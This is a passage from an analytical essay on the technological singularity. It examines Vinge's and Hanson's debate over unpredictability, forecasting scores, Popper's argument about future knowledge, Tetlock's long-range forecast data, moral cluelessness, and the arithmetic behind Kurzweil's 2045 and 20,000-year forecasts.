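Vinge's reply at first mostly satisfied Hanson (1998) that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". In a message in *Singularity* on the second day of the open debate, Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He said most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion more years of improving their technology. He considered Vinge radical for expecting this within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the last century without much increase in growth.

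Finney suggested that computers might come to supply most of the world's brainpower, and that problem-solving ability might grow in proportion. Hanson calculated that this ability would then double perhaps every two years, and was not sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. He also examined Yudkowsky's illustration, in which computers as intelligent as people take two years to double their own speed. Since they then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed is infinite. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers take to double in speed, so there was no sign that doubling times shrink in proportion to the thinking available. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to illustrate feedback, and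 that nothing justified extending the doublings forever.

Sullivan pointed out that the world could become strange without changing quickly, which in Bostrom's terms would be Unpredictability without Verticality. If human beings dissolved into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities", he wrote, a novelist might be unable to imagine any further stories, while an economist might observe only a modest increase in national product.

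Hanson wanted to hear from Vinge on the timing, and Vinge replied on 16 September. He repeated his two points and said that, given those, the form of the posthuman environment was "not at all specified or restricted". Anything further was speculation, which he enjoyed, and his speculations often conflicted with one another. "O.K. Uncle," Hanson replied the same day. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused. It now seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but did not make them part of the concept and would not elaborate on or defend them.

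The complaint is a bit harsh. Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change by comparing natural selection with human imagination, even if Hanson thought it inadequate. "Less understandable" also differs from "big", since a cure for every disease would be a big change that people could understand. If superhumans ever arrive, one could even test the mild claim by repeating the experiment with Mark Twain. A patient teacher would explain the new world to an intelligent adult, who might grasp how it works in a few days, as Vinge thought Twain could, or still not grasp it after ten years. The word "qualitatively" is too vague to set an exact threshold, but some results would clearly count against Vinge.

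Hanson was right, though, on the question that most readers bring to the subject. Vinge himself said that his two points did not restrict the form of the posthuman world, so by his own account they imply nothing about it. The strong claim did rule out any reliable description of that world, so one detailed forecast that succeeded for good reasons would have refuted it. The mild claim is far more believable because it rules out much less. It is compatible with Bostrom's tracks, with Hanson's fog, and with an excellent description of everything except the machinery. It also gives an advocate no excuse for declining to describe what comes next, since people may still be able to say a good deal about a world that is harder to understand than ours.

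Vinge's definite claims remained, but they were not part of the definition of the singularity. He still expected superhuman intelligence between about 2005 and 2030, a period with four years left as of 2026. His account of selves that merge and divide also remains, as a guess about one possible future.

Later scholars mostly defined their subject without Vinge's "opaque wall". Thorstad, following earlier writers, treats a singularity hypothesis as a claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate until there is a discontinuity in human history. This definition doesn't require the result to be unforeseeable. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book on superintelligence, Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under the word "singularity". Vinge kept his intuition, saying in a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering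 Vernor Vinge*, that he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people. He also brought up the goldfish again.

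## Whether "it cannot be predicted" is a prediction

In July 1998, two months before the open debate on Vinge's idea, Hanson argued about it on a mailing list with another subscriber, Eugene Leitl. Leitl had written that he did not see how anyone "who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about what lay beyond superhuman intelligence. On 16 July Hanson asked whether Leitl meant that forecasts Hanson might make now about 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than those one of his ancestors might have made in 1898.

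Leitl replied, "Essentially, yes." He said that if 2098 came after the singularity, a forecaster could safely rule out only what broke the laws of physics, which did not narrow the possibilities much.

Hanson answered on 17 July that to be more accurate, forecasters only have to put a higher probability on what turns out to be the right answer, and need not "safely exclude anything". He suggested six questions about his ancestor's descendants in 2098, including how many humans there would be among them, how much they would weigh, how old they would be when they died and which religion would be most common. Hanson thought that if he was rational and would give different odds from his ancestor on any of these, his forecasts should be better. He thought this would hold even if seeing more possibilities had led him to spread his odds more widely than the ancestor did.

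Hanson's argument has a small gap. People who change their odds for reasons they think are good always expect the new odds to do better, but sometimes the reasons are bad. In 1968, an American who had just read a best-seller about imminent famine might have forecast the next thirty years worse than her mother would have in 1938. But Leitl needed the much stronger claim that a century of extra information would not improve forecasts on average, even when it included the fact that people in rich countries had begun to live decades longer and have far fewer children.

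### What the claim can mean

Someone who says that nobody can predict the world after the singularity may only mean "I don't know". This describes the speaker's own knowledge and doesn't rule out any possible future. It also gives other people no reason to stop trying to predict, just as one person's ignorance of tomorrow's weather doesn't show that meteorologists can't forecast it.

Or he may mean that no one alive today can do better than chance. This is a bold claim, and it rules out successful forecasters rather than particular futures. It would be false if even one group of people turned out to have beaten chance on a long and fair list of questions. A single lucky guess would not disprove it, because with thousands of people guessing, somebody will be right about almost anything.

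He may also mean that the range of possible outcomes is wider than usual. Unlike the other two readings, this one is a forecast about the world. It shifts some probability from outcomes most people expect to outcomes most people would dismiss. If the world of 2098 turned out much as demographers and economists had projected in 1998, that would count against it.

People often move between these claims without noticing. Transpolitica, for instance, defends including unpredictability in its definition with the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a radioactive trigger. Nobody can predict when the atom will decay and set off the bomb, but the explosion will predictably be devastating. In the example, a forecaster can also be confident that people will argue about the attack on social media, but can't be confident about what legislators will do. This shows wide uncertainty about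 some questions, but a forecaster who knows that a city will be destroyed, and how people will react, is doing far better than chance.

### Scoring a forecaster who shrugs

The logarithmic score expresses Hanson's point in numbers. A forecast's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0 bits. One who gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 scores −1, and one who gave it 1/4 scores −2, so scores nearer to zero are better. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging, because it is highest when they state the probabilities they believe.

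Suppose that a committee has divided the possible political systems of 2098 into eight kinds. A forecaster who thinks the question hopeless gives each kind a probability of 1/8. She scores −3 bits whatever happens, since log₂ 1/8 = −3. Her rival puts 1/2 on one kind of system and 1/14 on each of the other seven. He scores −1 if his favourite comes about and about −3.81 if it does not. Over many questions of this sort, if his favourite happens half the time, he averages

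½ × (−1) + ½ × (−3.81) ≈ −2.40,

which is comfortably better than −3. To find out how often he has to be right, let *q* be the proportion of questions on which his favourite happens. He does as well as his rival when −*q* − 3.81(1 − *q*) = −3, which gives *q* ≈ 0.29. So he can back the wrong outcome seven times in ten and still beat equal odds. He has also excluded nothing, since he gave every outcome at least a 7% chance.

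If he has no skill, though, his favourite will happen only one time in eight, and he will average about −3.46, which is worse than if he had given every outcome the same probability. The claim that no one can beat chance therefore implies that people who favour some outcomes will, on average, score worse than if they had favoured none. Anyone who makes the claim is predicting this about every other forecaster, and the prediction could be tested with a long enough list of questions.

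Hanson's remark about wider odds also holds up. If the ancestor of 1898 put 93% on one outcome and 1% on each of the others, she would score about −0.1 when right and about −6.6 when wrong. Equal odds on every outcome would score better on average unless her favourite happened more than about 56% of the time. A descendant who had learned nothing in a hundred years except that his ancestor was overconfident could therefore forecast much better than she did.

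A claim that the range of possible outcomes is wider than usual can also be scored. Suppose a demographer has put 90% on a world population of 8 to 12 billion in 2100. After reading about mind uploading and human extinction, she cuts this to 50% and moves the other 40 percentage points outside the range. If the population turns out to be 10 billion, the change lowers her score by about 0.85 bits. If it turns out to be zero, or a trillion counting uploaded copies, the change raises her score by about 2.3 bits.

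### Equal odds over what?

The committee's choice of eight political systems was arbitrary. If it had listed five or fifty, "equal odds" would have given each system a different probability. This is an old problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them the same probability.

If there are two possible outcomes, that humans survive the singularity or that they don't, equal odds give survival a probability of 1/2. Splitting survival into people governing themselves and people living under the rule of machines makes three outcomes, and equal odds then give survival 2/3. Splitting extinction as well, into extinction by war, by disease and by machines, makes five outcomes and lowers survival to 2/5. The probability changes only because the outcomes are divided differently, since nobody has learned anything about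 the future.

The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a forecaster will say only that the world economy after a singularity will grow by between 1% and 100% a year. If she spreads her odds evenly over growth rates, there is a 50% chance that the economy will double in less than about 1.7 years. But she could have described the same range as doubling times of one to about 70 years. If she spreads her odds evenly over those, the chance of doubling in less than 1.7 years falls to about 1%. She can't defend either figure by saying that she knows nothing, because she would have to know something to choose between growth rates and doubling times.

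"It's totally unpredictable" therefore gives no odds on a question such as whether people will survive, not even fifty-fifty. Nobody can work out the odds from chance alone, or tell whether a forecaster has beaten them, until somebody fixes a list of questions and divides up the possible answers. Hanson chose a better standard than chance when he asked about 1898. His ancestor would have had a definite opinion about how long her descendants would live, and people could compare his odds with hers on any list of answers they both accepted.

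### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

Leitl mostly asserted that the future was unforeseeable. Popper had earlier argued for something similar, without relying on computers. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the view, which he attributed to Marxists, that scientific laws let us predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* lays out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences human history; nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow; therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.

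The argument depends mainly on its middle step. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold an example of Popper's that illustrates this. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

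MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new ideas. Many people imagined flying machines before anyone built one, but they only had to combine two ideas they already had, a bird and a machine. He also distinguished rational prediction from foretelling. A sixteenth-century prophet who happened to mention aeroplanes would have had no grounds for expecting them.

Mises Wire objects that Popper's middle step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but this does not show that there will be any. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam has any such questions. The objection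 seems right against Popper's claim to have a strictly logical proof. It matters less to the practical conclusion, since Mises Wire also thinks that things we don't know yet will probably influence history.

A more useful objection is that people can often foresee the effects of a discovery without knowing its content. The man in MacIntyre's example could have said, without inventing anything, "Within ten years someone will find an easier way to move heavy stones, and then we'll fetch them from further away." In 1900 a doctor could have predicted that a cure for tuberculosis would save large numbers of young adults, although nobody discovered streptomycin until the 1940s. Good likewise described an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, and drew conclusions from that without saying how to build one.

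This doesn't always work, because some discoveries answer questions that nobody has asked. Wilhelm Röntgen came across X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in tubes. Doctors had not been waiting for a way to photograph the bones of living patients, so an earlier forecaster would have had no obvious reason to think about its effects. Popper's argument is strong for discoveries like this, but much weaker for ones that people already want and can describe by their use. A forecaster might reasonably predict that a superhuman intelligence will cure most diseases, but have no idea what it will do that nobody has yet thought to want.

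MacIntyre also argued that no program could predict which unproved statements in some branch of mathematics people would prove in the next ten years. Such a program, he said, would need a procedure for picking out some of the statements that are provable but not yet proved, and a theorem of Alonzo Church's shows that no such procedure exists. But Church's theorem is about a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. It does not prevent anyone from being right about some statements, let alone from giving good odds. As an example, MacIntyre said nobody could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's proof, in the 1930s, of a theorem that much of computer science rests on. But David Hilbert had publicly posed the problem that Turing solved, and a well-informed mathematician in 1930 might have given decent odds that somebody would settle it, even if she guessed wrong about the answer.

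### A special time

Popper's argument, if it is sound, applies to every period, so it gives no reason to expect the years after a singularity to be harder to foresee than the years after 1957. MacIntyre said that computers able to simulate human behaviour, like people, could not predict their own radically new ideas or the results of decisions they had not yet made.

Hanson made the same demand of Leitl on 22 July 1998. Everyone agrees that prediction gets harder the further ahead people look, but Leitl seemed to be claiming that predicting across a special date, which Hanson called *S*, is harder than predicting over an equally long stretch of ordinary time. Hanson had been asking for arguments for this, and complained that Leitl kept repeating that prediction is difficult. Leitl had said that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes", and that posthuman "gods" were incomprehensible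 by definition. If he could predict what a posthuman would do, he wrote, it would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Friends are an example, because we can predict a good deal about them without thinking of them as toys.

Leitl could have found a better argument in MacIntyre, who listed four things that make human life partly predictable. People coordinate their days, so they eat, work and catch trains at expected times. Their behaviour shows statistical regularities, such as the tendency to catch more colds in winter. The laws of nature limit what they can do. And society has some causal regularities, such as the way class largely determined a person's education in nineteenth-century Britain. The laws of nature would remain after a singularity. But the other three depend on how human beings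 live, and all three might fail at about the same time if other kinds of mind were making most of the decisions. This would be a reason to expect special difficulty at *S*, though much more for questions about schooling or voting habits than for questions about the speed of light.

Advocates sometimes also appeal to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In an 1873 essay on determinism and free will, Maxwell called a system unstable if an infinitely small change in its present state can make a finite difference later. Nobody can predict such a system without perfect knowledge of its present state. He called the places where this happens singular points. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside after frost has loosened it, a spark that starts a forest fire and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". Transpolitica quotes this passage to show how tiny changes can have enormous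 and unforeseeable effects.

Maxwell himself drew a more moderate conclusion. He wrote that singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable fraction of a life, so people can often predict human conduct. They can predict the conduct of crowds with statistics, and that of people of settled character when their character governs the action. Even at a singular point, a forecaster knows something about the outcome. If a rock is balanced on a ridge between two valleys, she can't say which valley it will end up in, but she can give good odds that it will end up in one of them.

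Maxwell does favour Leitl's side in one sentence, where he says that every being above a certain rank has singular points, "the higher the rank the more of them". If he was right, a superhuman mind might have more of them than we do, and small accidents early in its life might send it in very different directions. Maxwell gave no evidence for this beyond his examples, and it is not obviously true. A powerful mind with a fixed purpose might correct for accidents better than people do, and so reach the same outcome despite them.

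### Forecasts that came due in 2022

Whether people can forecast decades ahead in ordinary times is partly an empirical question, but few researchers have tested it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that counts anything beyond five years as long-term, notes that little work exists on how effective long-term forecasts are. One reason is that researchers have to wait for the answers. Another is that old forecasts are often too vague to grade, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody is reliably measuring the relevant quantity when the forecast comes due.

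The existing figures are also hard to compare. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and coworkers, who found that technology forecasts succeeded about 38% or 39% of the time when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% of the time when they looked eleven or more years ahead. It also describes a set of 18 predictions, of which assessors in 2011 judged 13 (72%) to be right. The forecasters who scored 72% weren't necessarily five times as good as those who scored 14%, because their predictions may have been easier. For example, "a working fusion plant will open in 2041" is much harder to get right than "people will still be working on fusion in 2041". A reader can't tell whether 14% is good or bad without knowing how often a guesser would have been right.

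*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert political judgement, asked forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 all the outcomes were known. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997; eleven counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine in borders and secession.

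Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly. They left out Iceland and Fiji because those countries obviously will not build a bomb. Over 25 years, the answer was yes on 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

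They mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error averaged 0.034 over all three periods, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. The specialists' error grew from about 0.02 at five years to about 0.05 at 25 years. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the answers would be yes, and gave every country a 12% chance, would have had an error of about 0.105 at 25 years. When the specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others.

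Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. Their error averaged 0.097 and the others' 0.092, a difference well within the range of chance. Error grew two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons, and at 25 years both groups scored about 0.15. A forecaster who knew the true rate of change and applied it to every question would have scored about 0.17, so both groups still had a little skill.

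These results contradict the general claim that nobody can do better than chance 25 years ahead, but the evidence is narrow. The five nuclear cases involved only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the 1988 and 1997 groups both answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose between 0 and 10% for unlikely events, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever long-range skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

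*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, gives another sign that the questions were easy. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that did not, specialists' 25-year forecasts rated the first as more likely to go nuclear about 97% of the time, and generalists' forecasts did so about 89%. The follow-up suggests that most of the questions were easier than those in other forecasting tournaments, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or, most likely, a bit of both.

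The study's forecasts of nuclear war are the most relevant to a singularity. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007. The specialists would then have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. The people who had learned most about how the world normally works would have been worse at forecasting a break from it. The two groups gave almost the same odds over longer periods, around 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100, so expertise made little difference to those forecasts.

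The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it beyond 25 years. On this projection, shortly after the 50-year mark, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50%, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts still do better than that after a century. Always saying 50% is a weak benchmark for rare events, because always saying "no" will beat it too. The projection also assumes that the next century will resemble 1988 to 2022, which believers in a singularity deny.

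*how feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion, makes a similar extrapolation from much shorter forecasts by superforecasters, people whom researchers had picked out for their accuracy. It suggests that the results are at least compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly" as the questions reach further ahead. A commenter who had traded in prediction markets replied that there is no general answer, since the sun will almost certainly exist in ten years but nobody can say how a coin will land. The results on the nuclear and border questions support him, because the same people did much better on one subject than on the other.

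*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament in which participants forecast events for 2024, 2030 and 2050, partly so that researchers could test whether people who forecast well in the short run also do so in the long run. The full comparison won't be possible until around 2050, and researchers will learn little from it about life after a singularity unless one has happened by then.

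### Acting without a clue

If Leitl was right, we cannot know how our present choices will affect the world after a singularity. Bostrom had argued that this would leave nobody any reason to try to influence that world. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about all choices, which they call cluelessness.

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim of compassion. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, which the bandit could not have known. Nearly everything people do has effects of this kind, because even a small delay can change which children are conceived, and those children have children of their own. Earlier writers had hoped that an action's effects die away like ripples on a pond, but Lenman thought that many do not, and that the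 few we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. He suggested that choosing by them would be like choosing between plans for the D-Day landings because one would spare a dog a broken leg.

Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. A consequentialist can reply that people should choose by the consequences they can expect, since they can't do anything about the rest. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would produce a tyrant than that killing her would. The distant outcomes therefore cancel out, as they did in Bostrom's argument about steering, leaving the lives of the woman and her child as the reason to spare her.

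Hilary Greaves defended a version of this reply in *Cluelessness* (2016). Her version doesn't give all outcomes equal odds, so it avoids the problem of how to divide them up. The bandit may think one distant future a thousand times likelier than another, as long as he thinks each is as likely if he spares her as if he doesn't.

Greaves thought that this worked for what she called simple cluelessness, but that other cases, which she called complex cluelessness, were much harder. For example, a donor might give money to a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. The immediate effect is good, but saving children's lives may change how large a population becomes, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better in the long run and that it would be worse. The donor has no idea how to weigh these arguments, so she can't assume that they cancel.

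Suppose the foreseeable benefit of some policy is worth 5 units, and its long-run effect will be either +100 or −100. If the odds are exactly even, the long-run effects cancel and the policy is worth 5. But if we can say only that the chance of a good long-run effect is between 40% and 60%, the policy's expected value is between −15 and +25. Under some rules for handling such a range, we then can't say whether the policy is worth adopting. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that under one common rule of this kind, we couldn't even say that it is better to give to a highly effective malaria charity than to one that grants wishes to sick children.

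One way out is to insist that people choose a single probability anyway, say 52%, and act on it. This produces a decision, but the number may reflect little more than their mood. Another way out is to look for actions whose long-run effects are less ambiguous. Helping to prevent human extinction is the usual candidate, although someone who expects the future to be terrible could dispute even that.

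Choices about the singularity look more like the donor's problem than the bandit's. Building superhuman machines sooner might be better, because they could cure diseases, or worse, because people would have less time to make them safe. The uncertainty is wide, but it isn't symmetrical ignorance, and more thinking might narrow it.

A person who accepts that the range of outcomes is unusually wide should stop giving zero probability to things that are merely strange. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets minus infinity, and later successes can't make up for it. That is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend this score for forecasts of catastrophes. She should also be willing to give up something to have plans that she can change later. Even Leitl wanted to keep models of the world before superhuman intelligence, so that people could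 adjust their course "as we fall into the Singularity".

But wide uncertainty alone often doesn't tell someone which way to move. Suppose a woman of 35 is deciding whether to keep saving for retirement. If a singularity makes everyone rich, or kills everyone, her savings will have been pointless, which is a reason to save less. If it destroys the market for human labour and leaves people to live on what they already own, her savings will matter more than ever, which is a reason to save more. If nothing much happens, she will need an ordinary pension. To decide, she needs at least rough odds on these outcomes, and being told only that the future is unpredictable doesn't give her any.

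## Kurzweil's dated forecasts

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and put the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which computing power gets exponentially cheaper.

Kurzweil admits that nobody can say which company or design will win. In a Q&A on the first book's website, he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict how the whole gas will behave. The comparison is rough, since companies, unlike molecules, copy each other and can lose their funding. Even where it works, it gives a forecast of what computing will cost, and he needs further arguments to predict how people will live.

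### What has a date and what has a measure

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a sixth in which "the universe wakes up". The singularity begins with the fifth. In the 2024 version, he predicts that people will start connecting the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the 2030s, and that this will expand their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Intelligence would then spread through space, turning ordinary matter into computronium, matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

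Some of these forecasts are much easier to check than others.

| Forecast | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2020 | Prices, once people agree what counts as a calculation |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | The rules of a bet |
| Machines make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | A demonstration |
| People connect their brains to the cloud | 2030s | A demonstration, though he doesn't say how many people |
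| The machine intelligence created in one year is a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | 2045 | Nothing agreed, because intelligence has no such unit |
| Machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence | 2100 | Nothing agreed, for the same reason |
| Intelligence saturates the universe | None | Nothing that anyone could observe by a deadline |
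| Civilization remains human | None | Nothing, given how he defines "human" |

Kurzweil's forecasts start to get less definite before 2045 and continue to do so afterward. The subject matters as much as the date. He is most exact about the price of computing and least exact about what people will be like.

Forecasts as exact as Kurzweil's can turn out wrong. In 2020 a new graphics card costing about $700 performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetical operations a second. A thousand dollars therefore bought a few hundred times less computing than he had predicted, although the gap is narrower if much cruder operations are counted. In 2005 he said that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year, which would have multiplied it by about 260,000 by 2023. He now reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is about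 23 times less than he forecast, but someone who had expected steady yearly additions would have missed nearly all of the growth.

This matters for 2045 because he got that date from a calculation about hardware. He assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power, and a trillion dollars of yearly spending to buy 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times as much. Going from 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires a doubling about every nine months, but his 2024 book gives the actual doubling time as about sixteen months. At that rate, the increase would take 44 years and end around 2064, even if he had been right about 2020. He has kept the 2045 date but now ties it to a different figure, a millions-fold expansion of people's minds.

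*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, raises the more basic problem that it is unclear why a billionfold increase should be the point at which something happens, or why the developments Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s wouldn't already transform the world. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. But then 2045 is a deadline for an event that he hasn't described precisely. When the interviewer for the magazine profile *When Humans & Machines Merge* asked whether he could be wrong about the singularity, Kurzweil said that it might take "a few years longer".

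Some of Kurzweil's undated forecasts also make substantive claims. He writes that superhuman minds will appear to ordinary people as "devoted servants", meeting human needs with a trivial part of their powers. This rules out many outcomes, including human extinction and a world in which machines ignore us. He gives little reason to believe it beyond his expectation that the machines will emerge from human civilization and respect their origins.

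By contrast, Kurzweil's claim that civilization will stay human can hardly turn out false. He says that trying to go beyond our limits is what makes us human, so any successor that did the same would count. His forecast of how fast intelligence will fill the universe is also hard to disprove. He says it will expand at the greatest speed that information can travel, and that our descendants will find a way around the speed of light if one exists. He would be wrong if they never spread, but he doesn't say how long to wait before concluding that they won't.

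Kurzweil has become more cautious about describing life after the singularity. In 2005 he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the singularity, and thought that people could make meaningful statements about life there. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he writes that we can't say with confidence what that life will be like, and that the book is about the final period before the singularity.

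### Twenty thousand years

Kurzweil also predicts roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He says that this is about a thousand times the progress made in the twentieth century.

The sum is easy to reproduce. He says that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Suppose that it stood at one "year of progress" per calendar year in 2000. If each decade runs throughout at its opening rate, the century's total is

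10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230.

If each decade runs at its closing rate, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

If the rate rises smoothly, as he presumably means, the total is the area under the curve 2^(*t*/10) from *t* = 0 to *t* = 100, which is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,760.

His figure matches the closing rates, which apply the pace of 2010 even to the first day of 2001. He seems to have used the same shortcut elsewhere. A Nobel laureate had said in a debate that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed about the amount of work but replied that it would take only 25 calendar years because the rate of progress was doubling. The work would take 25 years at closing rates, but 30 if the rate grew smoothly.

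The comparison with the twentieth century holds up better. By any of the three methods, ten doublings multiply the previous century's total by 1,024. But in Edge's *The Singularity*, his spoken explanation of the idea, Kurzweil counts the twentieth century as 25 years of progress at today's rate, whereas in the book he counts it as 20. He gives the same figure of 20,000 years for the twenty-first century in both.

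A small change in the doubling time matters more than any of this. Smooth growth gives about 5,600 years of progress if the rate doubles every twelve years instead of every ten, and about 67,000 if it doubles every eight. To defend the figure of 20,000, Kurzweil would have to know the doubling time to within a year or so, which would require a way to measure progress.

Kurzweil's evidence is a set of charts of important events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. The gap after the origin of life was two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the Web was fourteen years. The points lie close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. He also plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History,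 to address the objection that he picked events that fit, and these lists showed the same trend.

That is a fair answer to the charge that he chose the events himself. But the compilers all lived at about the same time, and people remember more of the recent past than the distant past. Someone drawing up a list in 1900 would probably have put the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light close together at the end, and might have concluded that history was reaching its climax in 1900. The charts also count each event once, so the Web has as much weight as farming.

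Kurzweil wrote that the world would make as much progress between 2000 and 2014 as in the whole twentieth century, and the same amount again in the seven years after that. The twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, television, computers and, in rich countries, electricity in almost every home. The first fourteen years of this century brought smartphones, social media and cheap DNA sequencing. I suspect most people would say that he was wrong by a wide margin. But measured by transistors manufactured or letters of DNA read, progress in those fourteen years far exceeded that of the previous hundred.

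Kurzweil never settles what to count, so neither side can prove its case. His total does rule out a century in which technology stalls, but otherwise readers learn little more from it than they would from the phrase "much more progress than last century."

### A century in eight hours

In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess extends Kurzweil's shrinking intervals by repeated halving, from fourteen years to seven, 3.5, 1.75, and so on. After fifteen steps, about 27 years into the future, technological change equal to that of the whole twentieth century takes place in roughly eight hours. Bess finds this palpably absurd. He argues that exponential growth works well in mathematics but always stops in the physical world. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, each splitting atom sets off two more until the reaction uses up its fuel or blows it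 apart.

Kurzweil could reply that Bess has the arithmetic wrong. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, each further twenty years of progress doesn't take half as long as the last. Starting from 2000, the successive intervals are about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and they don't shrink to eight hours until the 2140s. Bess's intervals add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinitely fast in 2028, just as Yudkowsky's imaginary computers reached infinite speed after four years. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth will remain finite. But he invited the misreading by giving the first two intervals as fourteen and seven years, and by saying that in information technology the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

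Kurzweil also wouldn't accept that the conclusion is absurd. He writes that once scientists are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, an hour will bring a century of progress, which is faster than anything in Bess's series. This prediction depends on what he thinks machines will do, since his trend wouldn't reach such a rate until almost 2200. A chart of past inventions can't show whether he is right about the machines.

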